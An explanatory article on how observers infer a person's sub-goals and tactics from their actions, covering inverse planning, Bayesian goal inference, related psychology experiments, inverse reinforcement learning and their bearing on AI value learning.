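# Inferring a person's sub-goals and tactics from their behaviour

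## What does it mean to infer a person's sub-goals from their actions?

Inferring a person's sub-goals means working out from their actions what they are trying to achieve as a step towards something else. People often do this without noticing. For example, someone tries the door of a workshop, finds it locked, and walks to a drawer in the hall. An onlooker who knows the house understands that the person is fetching the key. If a shelf and a packet of screws are lying on the living-room floor, the onlooker also understands that the person wants the key to get the drill from the workshop. The onlooker has to infer the key, the drill and the connection between them, because the movement alone doesn't show them and the person is walking away from the drill.

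A *final goal* is an outcome that a person wants for its own sake, which in this case is perhaps a shelf on the wall. A *sub-goal* is an intermediate state that they want because it helps them reach a further goal, such as having the key or holding the drill. A *tactic* is the particular way they choose to reach a sub-goal in the circumstances. Going to the drawer is a tactic for getting the key; someone who believed the key was in a coat pocket would have the same sub-goal but go to the coat. In practice, observers often call a goal final because they have stopped asking what it is for. The shelf may itself be a sub-goal if the person wants it for their books, and wants the books off the floor to keep the peace at home.

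A *demonstration* is a record of each situation in the episode and the action the person took in it. It covers only the situations that came up. A *policy* is a rule that gives an agent's action, or the probability of each action, in every situation, so it also covers what this person would do if the drawer were empty or the workshop open. The policy comes from a *planner*, the procedure that turns goals and beliefs into actions. To write a planner as a program, a programmer needs to express the goals in a form the program can compute with. This is usually a *reward function*, which gives situations or actions a numerical score that stands for what the agent wants. A crude reward function for the workshop gives one point to any situation with the shelf on the wall and zero to any other. Holding the key earns no points, so it matters to an agent with this reward function only because the agent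 can't reach the shelf without it.

With R for the reward function, b for the beliefs and p for the planner, the policy π is

π = p(R, b).

A person who acts goes from the right-hand side of the formula to the left. An observer has a few values of π, the ones in the demonstration, and wants to recover the right-hand side. The sub-goals do not appear in the formula. They are part of how p works, the steps that led from the shelf to the drawer, so an observer who wants to infer them has to reconstruct the planning, not just a score for outcomes.

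### From a wanted outcome to an action

The walk to the drawer makes sense only for an agent that picks actions by their predicted results. Arbital, an online reference work on AI alignment, calls this "consequentialism". The word comes from moral philosophy, where it means the view that an act's results make it right or wrong, but Arbital uses it to describe how an agent chooses, not whether the choice is ethical. In Arbital's example, a traveller with no fondness for airports goes to one because going there now means being in Oxford tomorrow.

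According to Arbital, a consequentialist must be able to predict the outcomes of different actions, rank those outcomes, search for actions whose predicted outcomes rank high, and carry out those actions. The person at the locked door has to foresee that opening the drawer will produce the key, prefer a house with the shelf up to one without, think of the drawer, and go to it. A ranking alone is not quite enough, because predictions are usually uncertain. Suppose the key is probably in the drawer, while the neighbour certainly owns a drill but will take an hour to lend it. To choose between a likely quick success and a certain slow one, the person needs some sense of how much better one outcome is than another, which a ranking doesn't provide. Arbital therefore adds that a coherent agent needs a utility function, which assigns numbers to outcomes.

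*Backward chaining* is the search method that shows the sub-goals most plainly. The planner starts from the wanted outcome, finds what would bring it about, then finds what would bring that about, and so on until it reaches an action that is available now. Suppose a person wants to put a shelf on the wall. They need holes for the screws, so they need a drill. The drill is in the workshop, so they must get inside. The door is locked, so they need the key, and the key is in a drawer, so they must walk to the drawer. They can do that at once, so the planner stops there. Every step it found, except the walk, is a sub-goal.

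A chess program that looks many moves ahead works forward from the moves it could make now to their results, rather than backward from a goal, and Arbital still counts it as a consequentialist. So an observer who reconstructs a person's chain of sub-goals is claiming only that the person chose the action because of what it would lead to. The person need not have thought of the sub-goals in that order or put them into words.

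Human chains of sub-goals are also long and cross domains, so following one requires knowing something about every domain it passes through. Arbital gives the example of a player who makes a chess move to win a game, to win a tournament, to win prize money, to rent a car, to get to a supermarket for milk. An observer who knew all about chess but nothing about money could explain the move only as far as the end of the game.

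Some behaviour looks like the product of such planning but isn't. Spiders weave webs that catch prey, but natural selection shaped the weaving by keeping what had worked, without any model of the future. Arbital calls such systems pseudoconsequentialist. Its other examples are a rat that runs a learned route through a maze and a program that repeats whatever won its last games of Pong. The difference shows when the environment changes. Evolution did not adjust at once when people began to use birth control, and a rat that only repeats its turns will keep making them after someone has moved the walls. In a stable environment the two kinds of system may behave identically, so an observer who sees only the behaviour may be unable to tell them apart. People also act out of habit sometimes. Someone who has fetched the workshop key every Saturday for ten years may walk to the key drawer even when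 the workshop is already open.

### Running the process backwards

Backward chaining ends with the walk to the drawer, which is all the observer sees. From that walk, the observer must infer the key, the door, the drill, the holes and the shelf. *Consequentialist inference*, or reverse-engineering consequentialism, explains an action by finding a goal and beliefs that would have led a planner to choose it. The beliefs are as much a part of the explanation as the goal. If the key is actually on a hook beside the workshop door, the walk to the drawer still makes sense for someone who thinks the key is in the drawer. An observer who ignored beliefs would have to invent some other goal to explain the walk.

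In *Obsessed with goals*, a developmental psychology paper, Csibra and Gergely (2007) distinguish two kinds of inference, from action to goal ("What is the function of this action?") and from goal to action ("What action would achieve that goal?"). They hold that people combine the two in everyday understanding. In their example, an onlooker sees a friend busy in a kitchen. Once the onlooker takes the activity for coffee making, they can predict both a cup of coffee and the steps before it: the friend will get water from a tap or a bottle, heat it, and put coffee in some container. The onlooker divides the path to the goal into sub-goals, and these into smaller ones, down to single steps and grasps.

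These predictions make the guess testable. Suppose the friend reaches for a box of tea bags. The onlooker may decide that the friend wanted tea all along. Or they may keep the original goal and conclude that the friend mistakenly thinks the box contains coffee. Both readings fit the action, but they call for different responses. If the friend is mistaken, the onlooker can help by saying what is in the box.

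An onlooker can recognise each of a person's actions without understanding what they are for. Csibra and Gergely describe a friend who pours fresh coffee from one cup into another, washes the first cup in cold water, pours the coffee back, washes the second cup, and repeats this several times. The sequence is baffling until the onlooker notices that the coffee, which was too hot to drink, has cooled. The cold water cooled the cups, which cooled the coffee without diluting it. The onlooker has learned a goal they had not thought of and a way to reach it.

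Csibra and Gergely think humans read actions as means to ends largely because doing so supports this sort of learning. An animal that watches another can check the result against a short list of rewards such as food and shelter. No short list would be enough for humans, who use tools to make other tools and pursue goals with distant benefits, so almost any state of the world can be somebody's sub-goal. This is also why it is useful to know a person's sub-goals. An onlooker who has noticed only that the person walks to the drawer can't help if the drawer is empty. One who understands that the person wants the key can look for it elsewhere, and one who understands that they want the drill can lend them another.

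### Why alignment researchers want this

Alignment researchers try to make AI systems do what people want, and one obstacle is that people find it very hard to write down what they want in a form that a machine can follow. Their behaviour is easier to obtain. Filan (2020), introducing an interview with the researcher Rohin Shah, described one approach as watching humans do a task, inferring what they are trying to do, and then trying to do that well. *Imitation learning*, by contrast, trains a system to produce the actions a demonstrator would take, including the mistakes. If the demonstrator fumbles in the wrong drawer while looking for something, the system learns to do the same. A system that had inferred the purpose of the search could leave the fumbling out.

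The best-known technical form of the approach is *inverse reinforcement learning* (IRL), which infers a reward function from an agent's behaviour. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) places IRL among several methods that treat alignment as preference matching, in which a system serves one person by satisfying that person's preferences as fully as possible. This view doesn't specify which preferences the system should learn. The person in the hall prefers to have the key, and presumably also has some preference about how their life as a whole should go.

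### Ambitious and narrow value learning

In *Ambitious vs. narrow value learning*, an October 2015 essay on Arbital, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano pointed out that people who hope to build a machine that "learns what I want" may have very different projects in mind. In the ambitious version, the machine learns a person's preferences about the very long term, well enough to keep acting on those preferences if the person died tomorrow, or to rebuild the right sort of civilization if everybody did. Such a machine might replace the person's plans for the coming months or years with radically different ones if those seemed likely to achieve more of what the person really wants.

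*Narrow value learning*, in Christiano's sense, is learning the sub-goals and instrumental values that a person is pursuing now, an instrumental value being something they care about as a means. The machine learns that its user is trying to arrange an appointment for Tuesday and would like not to inconvenience anyone, or that the user is trying to fix a particular software bug without introducing new problems. It may correct a slip that the user would recognise as a slip. It does not go looking for something better to do with the user's Tuesday. In the hall, a narrow learner finds the key; an ambitious one might conclude that the person would be happier with fewer books. (Other writers use "narrow value learning" more loosely, for any method that produces the wanted behaviour within some limited domain, which would take in plain imitation.)

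Christiano thought the narrow project looked more tractable. An ambitious learner needs to know what people want even where they are unsure and contradict themselves when asked, such as how to balance their own welfare against other people's. Christiano doubted that there is a single thing called "what I want" in many of these cases. The learner must also extrapolate to choices that nobody has yet faced, about new technologies, which creatures matter, and population ethics, which includes the question of how many people there should be. He considered it unclear how to do this even with unlimited computing power. A narrow learner deals with things its user is already trying to do. Where the user's preferences are vague or inconsistent, it has to do at least as well as a person would, and make only the kind of improvement that people reliably accept as one. Its mistakes are also easier to discover,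 since a wrong guess about the appointment will come to light by Tuesday, while a wrong guess about the ideal civilization may never come to light.

Christiano also raised the obvious worry that correcting people's slips is not enough, because a sufficiently clever machine could make far better long-term plans than people can, and people will want to use such plans. He answered that the narrow approach can do more than it seems to, since some sub-goals are far-reaching. People want to stay in effective control of the AI systems they deploy, to acquire resources, and to understand the world and their own wishes better. A machine that had learned these aims could use all its ingenuity to pursue them. It would need a sound concept of "meaningful control", but it would not have to settle questions on which human intuitions conflict. It might also learn how people want to deliberate, and help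 them avoid errors on the way to conclusions that it could not foresee. Or it might keep helping with short-term goals, while people used that help to form and carry out very sophisticated plans. These are hopes more than results, and Christiano granted that the relation between narrow value learning and the control of superintelligent systems was not well understood. It is still disputed whether a machine can reliably learn people's means without learning their ends.

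In another essay on Arbital, Christiano grouped narrow value learners with imitation learners and "approval-directed" agents, which take whatever action their user would most approve of. He called all three "act-based" because they work from the user's short-term instrumental preferences. He expected such systems to tolerate errors well. Even a vague model of people is enough to predict that the user does not want to die, and a system that is roughly right will tend to ask the user what to do, so the user can correct it. Eliezer Yudkowsky, another alignment researcher, objected to this optimism. The drawback of act-based systems is that they have only as much foresight as their users.

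The same essay makes it harder to say where "narrow" ends. Christiano imagined a machine choosing a move in chess. A person could have preferences about the move itself (castling looks best), its consequences (keeping the bishop), the game (winning), what follows from winning (respect for the research team), and something as distant as a fulfilling life. They could also have preferences about the individual steps of thought that produce a move. He said he did not know which differences between these levels were important, or at what level learning becomes feasible. The workshop example has the same structure, since the key is the goal of the walk to the drawer and a means to the drill. "Narrow" is best understood as a direction across these levels, towards the things a person is doing now.

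### What stands in the way

Inferring goals is difficult at every level, for several reasons. The same actions can fit many goals. Csibra and Gergely give the example of a friend who pours water from a bottle into a cup. The friend may want to fill the cup, empty the bottle, cool the cup, measure the water or have a drink, and the pouring alone might not show which. People also plan imperfectly, and, as Filan noted, we do not know exactly how their behaviour falls short of optimal, so we cannot program the shortfall in. The search is also large, because there are countless ways to get a cup of coffee, including one that starts with planting a coffee bush in the garden. A human observer never considers that plan, and a program needs some way to ignore it. Finally, the goal may involve a concept that the observer lacks. Someone who had never come across a lock could watch a person walk to the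 drawer a hundred times, and predict the walk perfectly, without realising that the person wanted a key.

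## How can an observer work back from an action to a goal?

A planner turns goals and beliefs into actions, but no simple procedure turns the actions back into goals. An observer can, however, try goals out: suppose that the person wants the drill, work out what somebody who wanted the drill would do, and compare that with what the person did. *Inverse planning* does this systematically. The observer

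1. lists the goals the person might have, and gives each a *prior*, its probability before the person has done anything;
2. plans for each goal from the person's situation;
3. scores each goal by how probable the observed action would be for somebody who had it;
4. multiplies each prior by its score and rescales the results so that they add up to 1.

The last step is Bayes' rule, and the resulting probabilities are the *posteriors*. In symbols,

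P(goal | actions) ∝ P(actions | goal) × P(goal),

where the bar means "given" and ∝ means "is proportional to". The planner comes in through P(actions | goal), the *likelihood*. If people always took the best action, a single detour would rule out a goal for good. Most models therefore treat the person as *noisily rational*: they choose better actions more often, but not always. The usual formula is

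P(a | goal) ∝ exp(−β × C(a, goal)),

where C(a, goal) is the total cost of taking action a and then continuing optimally to the goal. Cost may stand for distance, time or effort. The number β sets how reliably the person picks the cheaper action. At β = 0 they choose at random, and as β grows they almost always take the cheapest course. Each extra unit of cost divides an action's probability by e to the power β, or about 2.7 when β is 1.

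### The walk to the drawer in numbers

In a simple model, the house is a line with the person at 0, the kitchen at −4, the locked workshop at −2, and the drawer with the key at +3. Each step left or right takes one unit of effort. The observer considers three goals and thinks them equally likely: tea from the kitchen, the drill in the workshop, or the key for its own sake. The person steps right, towards the drawer.

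| Goal | Total cost after a step right | Total cost after a step left | Probability of a step right (β = 1) | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tea | 6 | 4 | 0.12 | 0.06 |
| Drill | 8 | 10 | 0.88 | 0.47 |
| Key for itself | 3 | 5 | 0.88 | 0.47 |

The step count for the drill includes the trip to the drawer. A person at 0 who wants the drill must walk 3 steps to the key and 5 back to the workshop, so a step right keeps the total at 8, while a step left raises it to 10. This two-step difference makes a step right e² (about 7.4) times as probable as a step left.

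So a step away from the workshop is evidence that the person wants to enter it, and the probability that they want the drill rises from 0.33 to 0.47. This is because the workshop is locked. If it were open, the best route to the drill would lead left, and the same step right would cut that probability to about 0.11. An observer who didn't know about the lock would draw the wrong conclusion even with a good model of planning. The observer doesn't have to list "get the key" as a step towards the drill, because the planner finds that sub-goal when it plans for the drill.

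The step doesn't show whether the person wants the drill or only the key, since it is equally useful for both. Nor do the next two steps, although after all three the probability of tea has dropped to about 0.001. The two goals lead to different behaviour once the person has the key. Suppose the person can now either step left or stand still, and that standing still carries a penalty of 1 per turn if they still want something and none if they don't. Someone who wants the drill then steps left, back towards the workshop, with probability 0.73, while someone who wanted only the key has no reason to move and steps left with probability 0.27. One step back raises the drill's posterior probability to 0.73, two raise it to 0.88, and by the workshop door it is about 0.99. If the observer stops watching at the drawer, only the priors can favour one goal over the other. In ordinary life they favour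 the drill, because few people want keys for their own sake.

Priors can also outweigh an action. If the person usually makes tea at this hour, and the observer starts with 0.8 for tea and 0.1 for each of the other goals, tea is still slightly ahead after the first step right, at 0.35 against 0.32 for each of the others. The choice of β affects how much a single step counts. With equal priors and β = 0.1, the observer expects a lot of wandering, so tea still has a probability of 0.29 after the first step. With β = 3, that probability falls to about 0.001. An observer who sets β too high will treat a stumble as strong evidence about the person's goal.

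### Changing goals and errands

So far the person has had one goal and kept it. *Action understanding as inverse planning* (Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum, 2009) describes a woman who is walking down a street when she suddenly pauses, turns and runs the other way. She may be moving erratically towards her original destination, she may have changed her mind, or she may have finished an errand, such as posting a letter, and be rushing off to do the next thing. The paper models each explanation and compares the models with people's judgements.

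Baker and colleagues' *fixed-goal model* gives the agent one destination and treats every detour as noise. Their *changing-goal model* lets the agent switch goals after any action, with probability γ. The larger γ is, the less evidence from early in the path counts towards inferring the current goal. The *sub-goal model* lets the agent visit another place on the way to its destination, and a parameter κ sets the prior probability of such a stop. They also included a simpler *heading rule*, which uses only the latest movement and takes the goal to be whatever the agent moved towards. This is the changing-goal model with γ set to 1, so that earlier movements carry no information about the present goal.

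Participants watched animations of a dot moving through a maze 17 squares wide and 9 high. They were told that the dot was an intelligent alien heading for one of three places, marked A, B and C. A wall stood in its path, and in some versions the wall had a gap. In the first experiment, 16 participants watched 99 clips, each ending before the alien arrived, and rated how likely each place was to be its goal.

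The gap affected participants' judgements even when the alien didn't use it. When the alien walked around a solid wall, participants thought A and B about equally likely, since the path was a shortest route to both. When it walked around a wall with a gap, they thought B less likely, because an alien bound for B would have taken the short cut. This still influenced them a few steps later, when the alien's latest moves pointed equally towards A and B. They rated A nearly twice as likely, whereas the heading rule gave the two similar ratings.

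In the second experiment, participants saw a longer path and judged which goal the alien "had in mind" at an earlier moment. In the third, which was about sub-goals, twenty-three participants watched up to four complete journeys by the same alien, most of them from different starting points but all ending in the same place. They then judged whether, from a new start, it would take the direct path or one that passed through a suspected sub-goal. Baker and colleagues cross-validated the models' correlations with people's average judgements so that a model with more parameters would gain no unfair advantage. The correlations were as follows.

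| Model | Goal at the moment | Goal at an earlier moment | Path from a new start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed goal | 0.82 | 0.57 | −0.03 |
| Changing goal | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.54 |
| Sub-goal | 0.93 | 0.58 | 0.96 |
| Heading rule | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.54 |

The first column is weak evidence that people use anything as elaborate as inverse planning, because the heading rule comes within 0.01 of the best model. In most clips the alien simply walked towards what it wanted, so all the models produced much the same answer. The differences came mainly from a small set of clips with the gap. The second column is strong evidence against a single goal for the whole path, but the fixed-goal and sub-goal models could not have done well there, because they produce the same answer for every moment of a journey.

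The models' predictions differ most in the third column. The fixed-goal model always predicted the direct path. The changing-goal model and the heading rule, which Baker and colleagues had to extend for this task, treated a past detour as a change of mind and so predicted more changes at random places. The sub-goal model's predictions tracked people's judgements as the number of journeys grew. Participants inferred a sub-goal more readily when the detour was long, because an alien heading only for its destination would have to take many unlucky steps to make a long detour. They also became more confident when journeys from different starting points passed through the same square.

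An observer could explain any path perfectly by adding a sub-goal at every bend, but each extra sub-goal lowers the explanation's prior probability. Under Bayes' rule, the observer should therefore add one only if the detour would be improbable enough without it to outweigh the lower prior. Baker and colleagues give the example of a walk home from work. One small deviation may mean nothing, but someone who passes the same market whether they are coming from the office or the doctor's probably intends to go there.

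The model with changing goals best fitted participants' judgements in the first two experiments, and the model with sub-goals fitted best in the third. Baker and colleagues also calculated how probable each model made the whole set of animations in an experiment. In each case, the model that made the animations most probable was also the one that best matched the participants. Perhaps people choose the kind of goal that best explains what they are watching. However, the evidence comes from small groups at one university, and the instructions told participants that the dots were intelligent and had goals.

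The sub-goals in the third experiment are more like errands than like the key. Visiting the intermediate square lengthens the alien's trip and doesn't help it reach its destination. The model represents the alien's wish to visit the square but no reason for it. *Inferring the Future by Imagining the Past* (Chandra, Chen and colleagues, 2023) tests a case much more like the workshop. An agent in an 8 × 8 grid wants one of several gems, but locked doors block the way and each needs the right key. Participants saw a single still picture. When it showed the agent next to the green key, they inferred that the agent was fetching the key because it wanted the blue gem.

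A still picture contains no actions, so the model has to reconstruct how the agent got there. For each gem, it weights routes through the agent's present square by how probable they would be for a noisily rational agent that wanted the gem. It also divides each weight by the route's length, since the picture could have been taken at any point along the route. Earlier researchers had generated whole routes and discarded those that missed the square, which took over 300,000 sampled routes per goal on a 7 × 7 grid. Chandra and colleagues used a technique from computer graphics to extend routes backwards in time from the observed square, and got similar results with 10 samples. Their model's inferences correlated strongly with those of 200 participants across this task and two others. People do, then, treat a key as a means to what is behind the door. But participants were asked which gem the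 agent wanted, so they never had to decide whether it wanted the key for itself.

### Unknown beliefs

The observer in the worked example assumed that the person knew where the key was. Without that assumption, the observer considers pairs of goals and beliefs instead of goals alone. Suppose the person wants either tea or the drill, and thinks the key is either in the drawer or on a hook by the workshop door. The observer gives the four pairs equal probability at first. Someone who wants the drill and thinks the key is in the drawer would step towards the drawer with probability 0.88. The probability is 0.12 for each of the other pairs, because anyone who wants tea, or who wants the drill but thinks the key is on the hook, would tend to go left. After seeing a step towards the drawer, the observer assigns a probability of 0.71 to the person wanting the drill and thinking the key is in the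 drawer. The total probability that the person wants the drill is now 0.81, as is the total probability that they think the key is in the drawer. If the observer can see the key on its hook, they can also infer that the person is probably wrong about where it is.

Beliefs can change on the way, for example when the person opens the drawer and finds it empty. *Adaptive Social Learning using Theory of Mind* (2025) gives a formula that covers this. For an observer who can see the state of the world at each moment, it reduces to

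P(g, b₀…b_T | a₁…a_T) ∝ P(g) P(b₀ | s₀) ∏ₜ P(aₜ | bₜ₋₁, g) P(bₜ | sₜ).

Here g is the goal, and aₜ, bₜ and sₜ are the action, belief and state at time t. Each step contributes two factors to the product. The first is the probability of the action given the goal and the person's belief just before acting, and the second is the probability of the new belief given what the person could see. If the state is also hidden from the observer, the formula sums over the possible states.

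*Rational quantitative attribution of beliefs, desires and percepts in human mentalizing* (Baker, Jara-Ettinger and colleagues, 2017) tested a model of this kind with animations of a student looking for lunch. Three food trucks (Korean, Lebanese and Mexican) share two parking spots, so at least one is always missing. The student can see the Korean truck from his office. He walks past it and around a building, finds the Lebanese truck, turns back and buys Korean food. Participants inferred that he liked Mexican food best and had wrongly expected to find the Mexican truck behind the building, even though that truck never appeared on the screen.

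Over 73 such scenarios, the model's estimates correlated at 0.91 with the average ratings of 16 participants for what the student wanted, and at 0.78 for what he had believed. In a version where the student always knew where the trucks were, the correlation was 0.72 for desires, and there was none for beliefs. A version where walking took no effort did little better, at 0.75 and 0.10. A detour is evidence of a desire only if it takes effort, so an observer who ignores effort infers both desires and beliefs less accurately.

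These results are strong but need qualifying. A rule that mapped the student's movements directly onto ratings, with no model of his mind, predicted beliefs about as well as the full model (0.77), although it did worse on desires (0.62) and needed ten fitted weights. Its predictions for beliefs fell mostly into two clusters and missed the gradations in people's answers. The full model's success with desires also came from distinguishing seven broad types of scenario, and within a type its predictions had no detectable relation to people's ratings. Baker and colleagues had left out five scenarios that made no sense for a rational student, so the test provides little evidence about how people interpret irrational behaviour.

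In their second experiment, participants could not see the food and had to work out where three carts stood by watching someone search for his favourite. He might look north, then west, then return north, which suggests that the cart he liked second best was in the north and the one he liked least was in neither place. The model's predictions correlated with participants' judgements at 0.91, against 0.61 for the movement rule. An observer can therefore also use inverse planning to learn about the world. For example, if a person opens the drawer and then starts searching coat pockets, an onlooker can infer that the drawer is empty.

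### Tests with staged behaviour and with bodies

Using a model to change what people infer is a more demanding test than checking whether its answers correlate with theirs. *Acting as Inverse Inverse Planning* (Chandra, Li and colleagues, 2023) did this with a cartoon in which a robot and a living cube of cheese move around a kitchen. Each may want to reach a pink or a green floor tile, and the robot, which is stronger, may also want to help the cheese or get in its way. When the robot followed the best plan for a helpful robot, the result could be hard to interpret. In one animation the cheese was already on its tile, so the robot went to its own, as an indifferent robot would have done, and the inverse planner could not distinguish a helpful robot from an indifferent one.

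The researchers then had a program search for animations that would lead an inverse planner to assign a high probability to the robot helping. In the one it found, the robot pushes the cheese to the pink tile and steps back. In one of their studies, viewers were nine times more likely to recognise the relationship between the characters in animations made this way than in those made by ordinary planning. This is good evidence that inverse planning captures something about how people interpret behaviour. It also means that the best action for achieving a goal may not be the one that reveals it most clearly. People who want an onlooker to understand their purpose may take a less efficient route, and people who want to mislead can exploit the same inference. The program could produce plot twists in which the robot appears to help by pushing the cheese to its tile, then keeps pushing until it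 has trapped it against a wall.

All these agents are points or simple figures on a grid. Real people have hands and can drop things. Shah, Saeed and colleagues (2026), in *A computational framework for understanding embodied plans*, gave the planner a jointed body and a rough simulation of physics. It assigns a probability to a whole plan π rather than to one action at a time:

P(π | goal) ∝ exp(−κ × C(π)).

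The constant κ plays the same role as β (it is unrelated to the κ in the sub-goal model), and the cost C is the energy of the movements. The goal is a final arrangement of building blocks. The observer's model needs to include physics because a good plan may use it. In one trial, a person picks up a red block, and the blocks it was supporting fall into exactly their goal positions. An observer whose model left out gravity would need another explanation for why the person never touched those blocks.

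Sixty participants saw a first action and chose between two possible final arrangements, or saw the final arrangement and chose between two possible first actions. The model's output correlated with their choices at 0.88. In another experiment, more about tactics than goals, people judged whether somebody had rearranged the blocks with one hand or both, and the correlation was 0.93. In both experiments the model did better than simple geometric rules, OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.0 and a version of the model without physics, though the ChatGPT comparison doesn't show how later models would do. People also tended to answer more slowly when the model gave the two options closer probabilities, which is a small hint that it reflects something about how people judge, not only what they conclude. However, an onlooker in a real room faces far more than two options.

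### From a list of goals to a reward function

Every test so far gave the observer a list of possible goals: three letters, three trucks, a few gems, or two arrangements of blocks. Chandra and colleagues' method for still pictures plans for each goal in turn, so doubling the list doubles the computation, and in an ordinary house the list of possible goals has no obvious end.

One response is to propose goals as they become relevant. In *Infinite Ends from Finite Samples* (2024), the observer guesses at goals from cues in the scene, then uses inverse planning to discard guesses that would make the person's actions irrational. In the hall, a drawer might bring to mind the things people keep in drawers, and the locked door would make the key a better explanation than the batteries. The paper compares this method with people in a word-spelling task. Some rounds are easy to solve by guessing,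 others need planning to eliminate bad guesses, and some begin in a way that suggests the wrong word. An ideal observer who considered every English word would not be misled by those openings, so people's errors in those rounds can show whether they work from a few guesses.

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) replaces the list with a reward function, which can represent how much a person wants each of several things. A common form is a weighted sum of features,

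R(s) = w₁f₁(s) + w₂f₂(s) + … + wₖfₖ(s),

where each feature f describes something about the situation s, and each weight w is how much the person cares about it. In the house, the features might be having tea, having the drill, having the key and having taken another step, the last with a negative weight. Each of the three goals in the worked example then corresponds to a positive weight on one feature and zero on the other two. Other weights describe people the list left out, such as someone who wants both the drill and tea, but would give up the tea if the kitchen were much further away. The food-truck model already did a little of this, since it estimated how much the student valued each truck.

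Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, began with an observer who knows the person's whole policy and takes it to be optimal. A reward function fits if, in every situation, the person's action leads to at least as much total reward as any alternative:

Q(s, π(s)) ≥ Q(s, a) for every situation s and action a.

Here π(s) is the action the policy gives in s, and Q(s, a) is the total reward, usually with later rewards counting for less, from taking a in s and following the policy afterwards. Each comparison rules out some reward functions, but many normally remain, so the observer needs a further reason to choose among them. The Gradient's *Learning from humans* explains that Ng and Russell added an adjustable penalty to favour simple reward functions that are zero in most situations. They also gave a method for an observer who has only sampled episodes of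 behaviour, evidence much closer to what an onlooker in a hall has.

Later versions, including Bayesian IRL, allow for mistakes. The Bayesian version is inverse planning with a reward function in place of the goal:

P(R | actions) ∝ P(actions | R) × P(R).

The probability of an action now rises exponentially with the total reward it leads to, which is the earlier rule with reward instead of cost. Because the weights can take infinitely many values, the observer can no longer check every candidate and must search or sample among them.

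A learned reward function can remain useful when the situation changes. If the key has moved from the drawer to the hook, a machine that has copied the person's walk will still go to the drawer, while one that has learned how much the person values the drill, and has the key's new location, can make a new plan. It can also plan for a different body, such as a robot that is too wide for the hall.

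In *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Abbeel and Ng (2004) used the weighted form for tasks such as driving, where people find it hard to write down how they weigh one aim against another. They assumed that an expert is trying to maximise some weighted sum of known features, and their algorithm searches for a policy that does about as well by the expert's own standard. They proved that it finds one after a small number of rounds, though it may never recover the expert's reward function. That may be enough for a machine that only has to drive, but an observer who wants to know what the driver was trying to do needs the reward function itself.

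## How does inferring a goal differ from forming a concept?

When a reward function is built from features, such as having the key or having the drill, each feature is a concept the observer must already have. For example, the observer must be able to tell when somebody has a key. Learning what a key is and learning that a person wants one are different tasks, but they are easy to confuse because the observer generalises from examples in both.

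*Concept formation* is learning a category that sorts things or situations into instances and non-instances. The learner sees examples x₁, x₂ and so on, often with labels y₁, y₂ that mark each as an instance or not, and looks for a rule c that gives the right labels:

c(xᵢ) = yᵢ for every example.

To find the rule, it looks for what the instances have in common and the others lack. After enough keys, coins and bottle openers, it can recognise a key it has never seen. In consequentialist inference, the observer sees actions a₁, a₂ and so on in situations s₁, s₂, and looks for a goal g and beliefs b from which a planner p would have produced them:

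p(g, b) chooses aᵢ in sᵢ.

An inferred goal describes what the person expected their actions to bring about. That outcome need not be a feature the actions share, and it may not be visible in the scene.

Bayes' rule applies to both tasks because each involves inferring a hidden cause from data. Whether an example fits a concept depends only on the example, while inferring a goal also requires considering what the agent could have done but didn't, such as going through the gap in Baker and colleagues' maze. These alternatives matter because a planner chooses an action by comparing it with the others available.

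### Why similarity is a poor guide

Suppose an observer tries to find a person's sub-goals by grouping actions that look alike. The left-hand column below lists three ways of getting into the locked workshop.

| Action that serves to open the workshop | Action that looks like it | Purpose of the second action |
|---|---|---|
| Working at the lock with a bent wire | Working at the lock with a thin brush | Stopping the lock from jamming |
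| Taking the key from the drawer | Taking batteries from the drawer | Getting a torch to work |
| Asking a neighbour to bring the spare key | Asking a neighbour for an egg | Baking a cake |

Grouping the actions by appearance pairs actions from different rows, and no group corresponds to getting into the workshop. One action can also serve many goals. A person who takes the key from the drawer may want to get the drill, lend the key to a sister, or hide it from a child.

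The observer could group actions by their results instead. If all three attempts succeed, each ends with the workshop open, but also with a colder hall, because the workshop has no heating. The observer can't tell from these results alone which one the person wanted and which was a side effect. Or all three attempts might fail, because the wire snaps, the drawer is empty and the neighbour is out. The workshop is then still shut at the end of every recording, so a concept learner has no example of the goal to study.

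Even infants seem able to infer a goal from a failed attempt. In *Understanding the intentions of others* (1995), the psychologist Andrew Meltzoff had 18-month-olds watch an adult whose hands slipped off the ends of a dumbbell-shaped toy while trying to pull it apart. When the infants got the toy, they pulled it apart about as often as infants who had watched the adult succeed. Infants who saw a mechanical device slip off in the same way pulled the toy apart far less often. Huang, Heyes and Charman (2002) later suggested a simpler explanation, that a failed attempt draws attention to the parts of the toy that move, so infants discover what the toy can do without considering what the adult wanted. The comparison with the machine counts against this, though infants might just pay more attention to a person.

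A purpose can still define a category. "Actions meant to get into the workshop" is a concept, and a teacher could label examples of it. But if the person starts unscrewing the door's hinges, the learner has to work out what removing them would lead to, and whether the person is likely to have thought of that, to classify the action correctly. A learner that can do this for any action has something that functions as a planner.

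Christiano discussed a similar boundary when he restated Yudkowsky's argument about prediction. He thought the argument mostly right and disagreed mainly about what alignment researchers should do as a result. A direct search for a good predictor can solve some prediction problems, while others seem to need something that reasons about consequences. Christiano mentioned another researcher's rough cutoff, that engineers can train a system to do directly whatever a person can do in a tenth of a second. Predicting an intelligent agent's behaviour falls outside that cutoff. A good predictor of people depends on reasoning about consequences, so asking for "just" a predictor doesn't necessarily make the problem simpler. By the tenth-of-a-second test, recognising a key is easy to train, while working out why somebody has left the workshop to fetch one probably isn't. The cutoff is a rule of thumb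 about how hard a problem is, which is not quite the same as whether it involves a concept or a goal, since some concepts take a person much longer than a tenth of a second to apply.

### Goal concepts

The idea of a *goal concept* combines concepts and goals. Yudkowsky (2016), in *Goal-concept identification*, asked how someone could tell a very capable machine that they want a strawberry, and not a plastic one. He deliberately limited the problem, leaving out whether the machine might mug somebody for the strawberry, what other harm its plan might do, and what "strawberry" ought to mean in philosophically awkward cases. He assumed that the people giving the instruction know what they mean well enough and only have to communicate it.

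Yudkowsky defined a concept as something that sorts states of the world, or of part of it, into positive and negative instances, either sharply or by degrees. A goal concept then describes the set of worlds that an agent is trying to steer towards. This works for an agent content with any outcome in the set. For an agent that prefers some outcomes to others, he replaced the set with a utility function.

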